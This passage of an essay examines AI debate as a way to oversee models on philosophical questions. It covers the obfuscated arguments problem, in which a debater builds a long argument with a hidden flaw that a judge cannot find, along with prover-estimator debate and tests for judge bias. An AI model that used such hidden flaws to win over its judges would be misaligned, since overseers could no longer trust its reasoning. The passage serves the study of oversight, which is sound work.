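Another option is not to reward winning. Bailey had models with different worldviews discuss topics such as justice without telling them to persuade anyone, so they had no reason to bluff. After each round the models reflected on the discussion, and some could then rewrite parts of their own instructions. Those that could did better than the others in all three tournaments. But judges decided the tournaments by comparing answers in pairs, so it is hard to conclude more than that the judges preferred those models' answers. Removing the judge from training doesn't help much if we still need one to find out whether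 the training worked.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even an unbiased judge can fail if an argument is long enough. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single step that the judge can check, perhaps without understanding half the words in it. Alice can't keep moving her complaint to other pages because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

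This works if Alice knows where the mistake is. But suppose Bob has built a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. One of the steps must be wrong, but they all look fine to Alice, and perhaps to Bob too. If she picks a step at random, she will almost certainly be wrong and lose. The judge can't simply rule against long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an argument like Bob's is easy to make but may be practically impossible to refute.

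Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to say which one is false. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

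In the example, Alice could give each of Bob's 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so she has cast serious doubt on his conclusion without finding the flaw. If Bob doesn't know where it is either, he can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong.

But Alice could say the same about an honest argument with 1,000 true steps. Each of her estimates would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for Bob to exploit. The guarantee therefore requires true claims to have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims shift slightly. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

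Some philosophical arguments may be stable in this sense, particularly short ones with a few independent lines of support. Long chains of plausible steps towards a surprising conclusion are not, and philosophers have written many of them. Philosophers might even benefit from a rule that makes it harder to win with such chains. But a judge still decides the smallest claims, so the method addresses hidden flaws without correcting the judge's biases.

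### Checking a judge without an answer key

We can detect some of a judge's biases without knowing the right answers. If two identical copies debate many questions and the first speaker wins 60% of the time, the judge is giving weight to the order. Irving and colleagues suggest running each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as Go does for White. They also suggest asking the judge for her opinion after every statement. If her opinion is still swinging at the end, the verdict depends on who spoke last.

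A judge can also be tested with a single advocate. Before Arnesen and colleagues retrained their judge, it agreed with a single consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer only half the time. So the judge must have accepted a wrong answer in at least 22% of cases. We can work this out without knowing any of the answers, as long as exactly one of the two options is right and the consultant's side is random. The same test would work on philosophical questions. We could show a judge the best case for a thesis on one day and the best case against it on another, and a judge who accepted both would have made a mistake whether or not the thesis is true.

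We could also mix invalid arguments into the debates and see whether the judge catches them, especially when she likes the conclusion. Lean can confirm that an argument is valid or that it has a counterexample. If the judge rejects a fallacy for a view she opposes but accepts the same fallacy for a view she holds, she is letting the conclusion influence her. The models inside ArgRank would have failed this test.

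We could test judges on questions with known answers, such as questions about a short story, and trust those who do well. This is reasonable, but their skill may not carry over to philosophy. A judge may be excellent at spotting a misleading quotation and still have a strong prejudice about what makes an action free.

Irving and colleagues expected this worry. They note that one can easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for hard moral questions, where the judge would have to give up a wrong moral opinion. They propose finding a subject on which people tend to give biased answers and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. That would be worth doing, but we can measure a bias only if we know what an unbiased answer looks like.

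Suppose a judge always rules that people have free will. Her ruling doesn't depend on who speaks first, her opinion settles early, a lone advocate for the other side never persuades her, and she catches every planted fallacy. She may understand the question better than the debaters do, or she may have believed in free will since childhood and be impossible to persuade. She would pass these tests either way, and a program trained on her verdicts would learn to defend free will.
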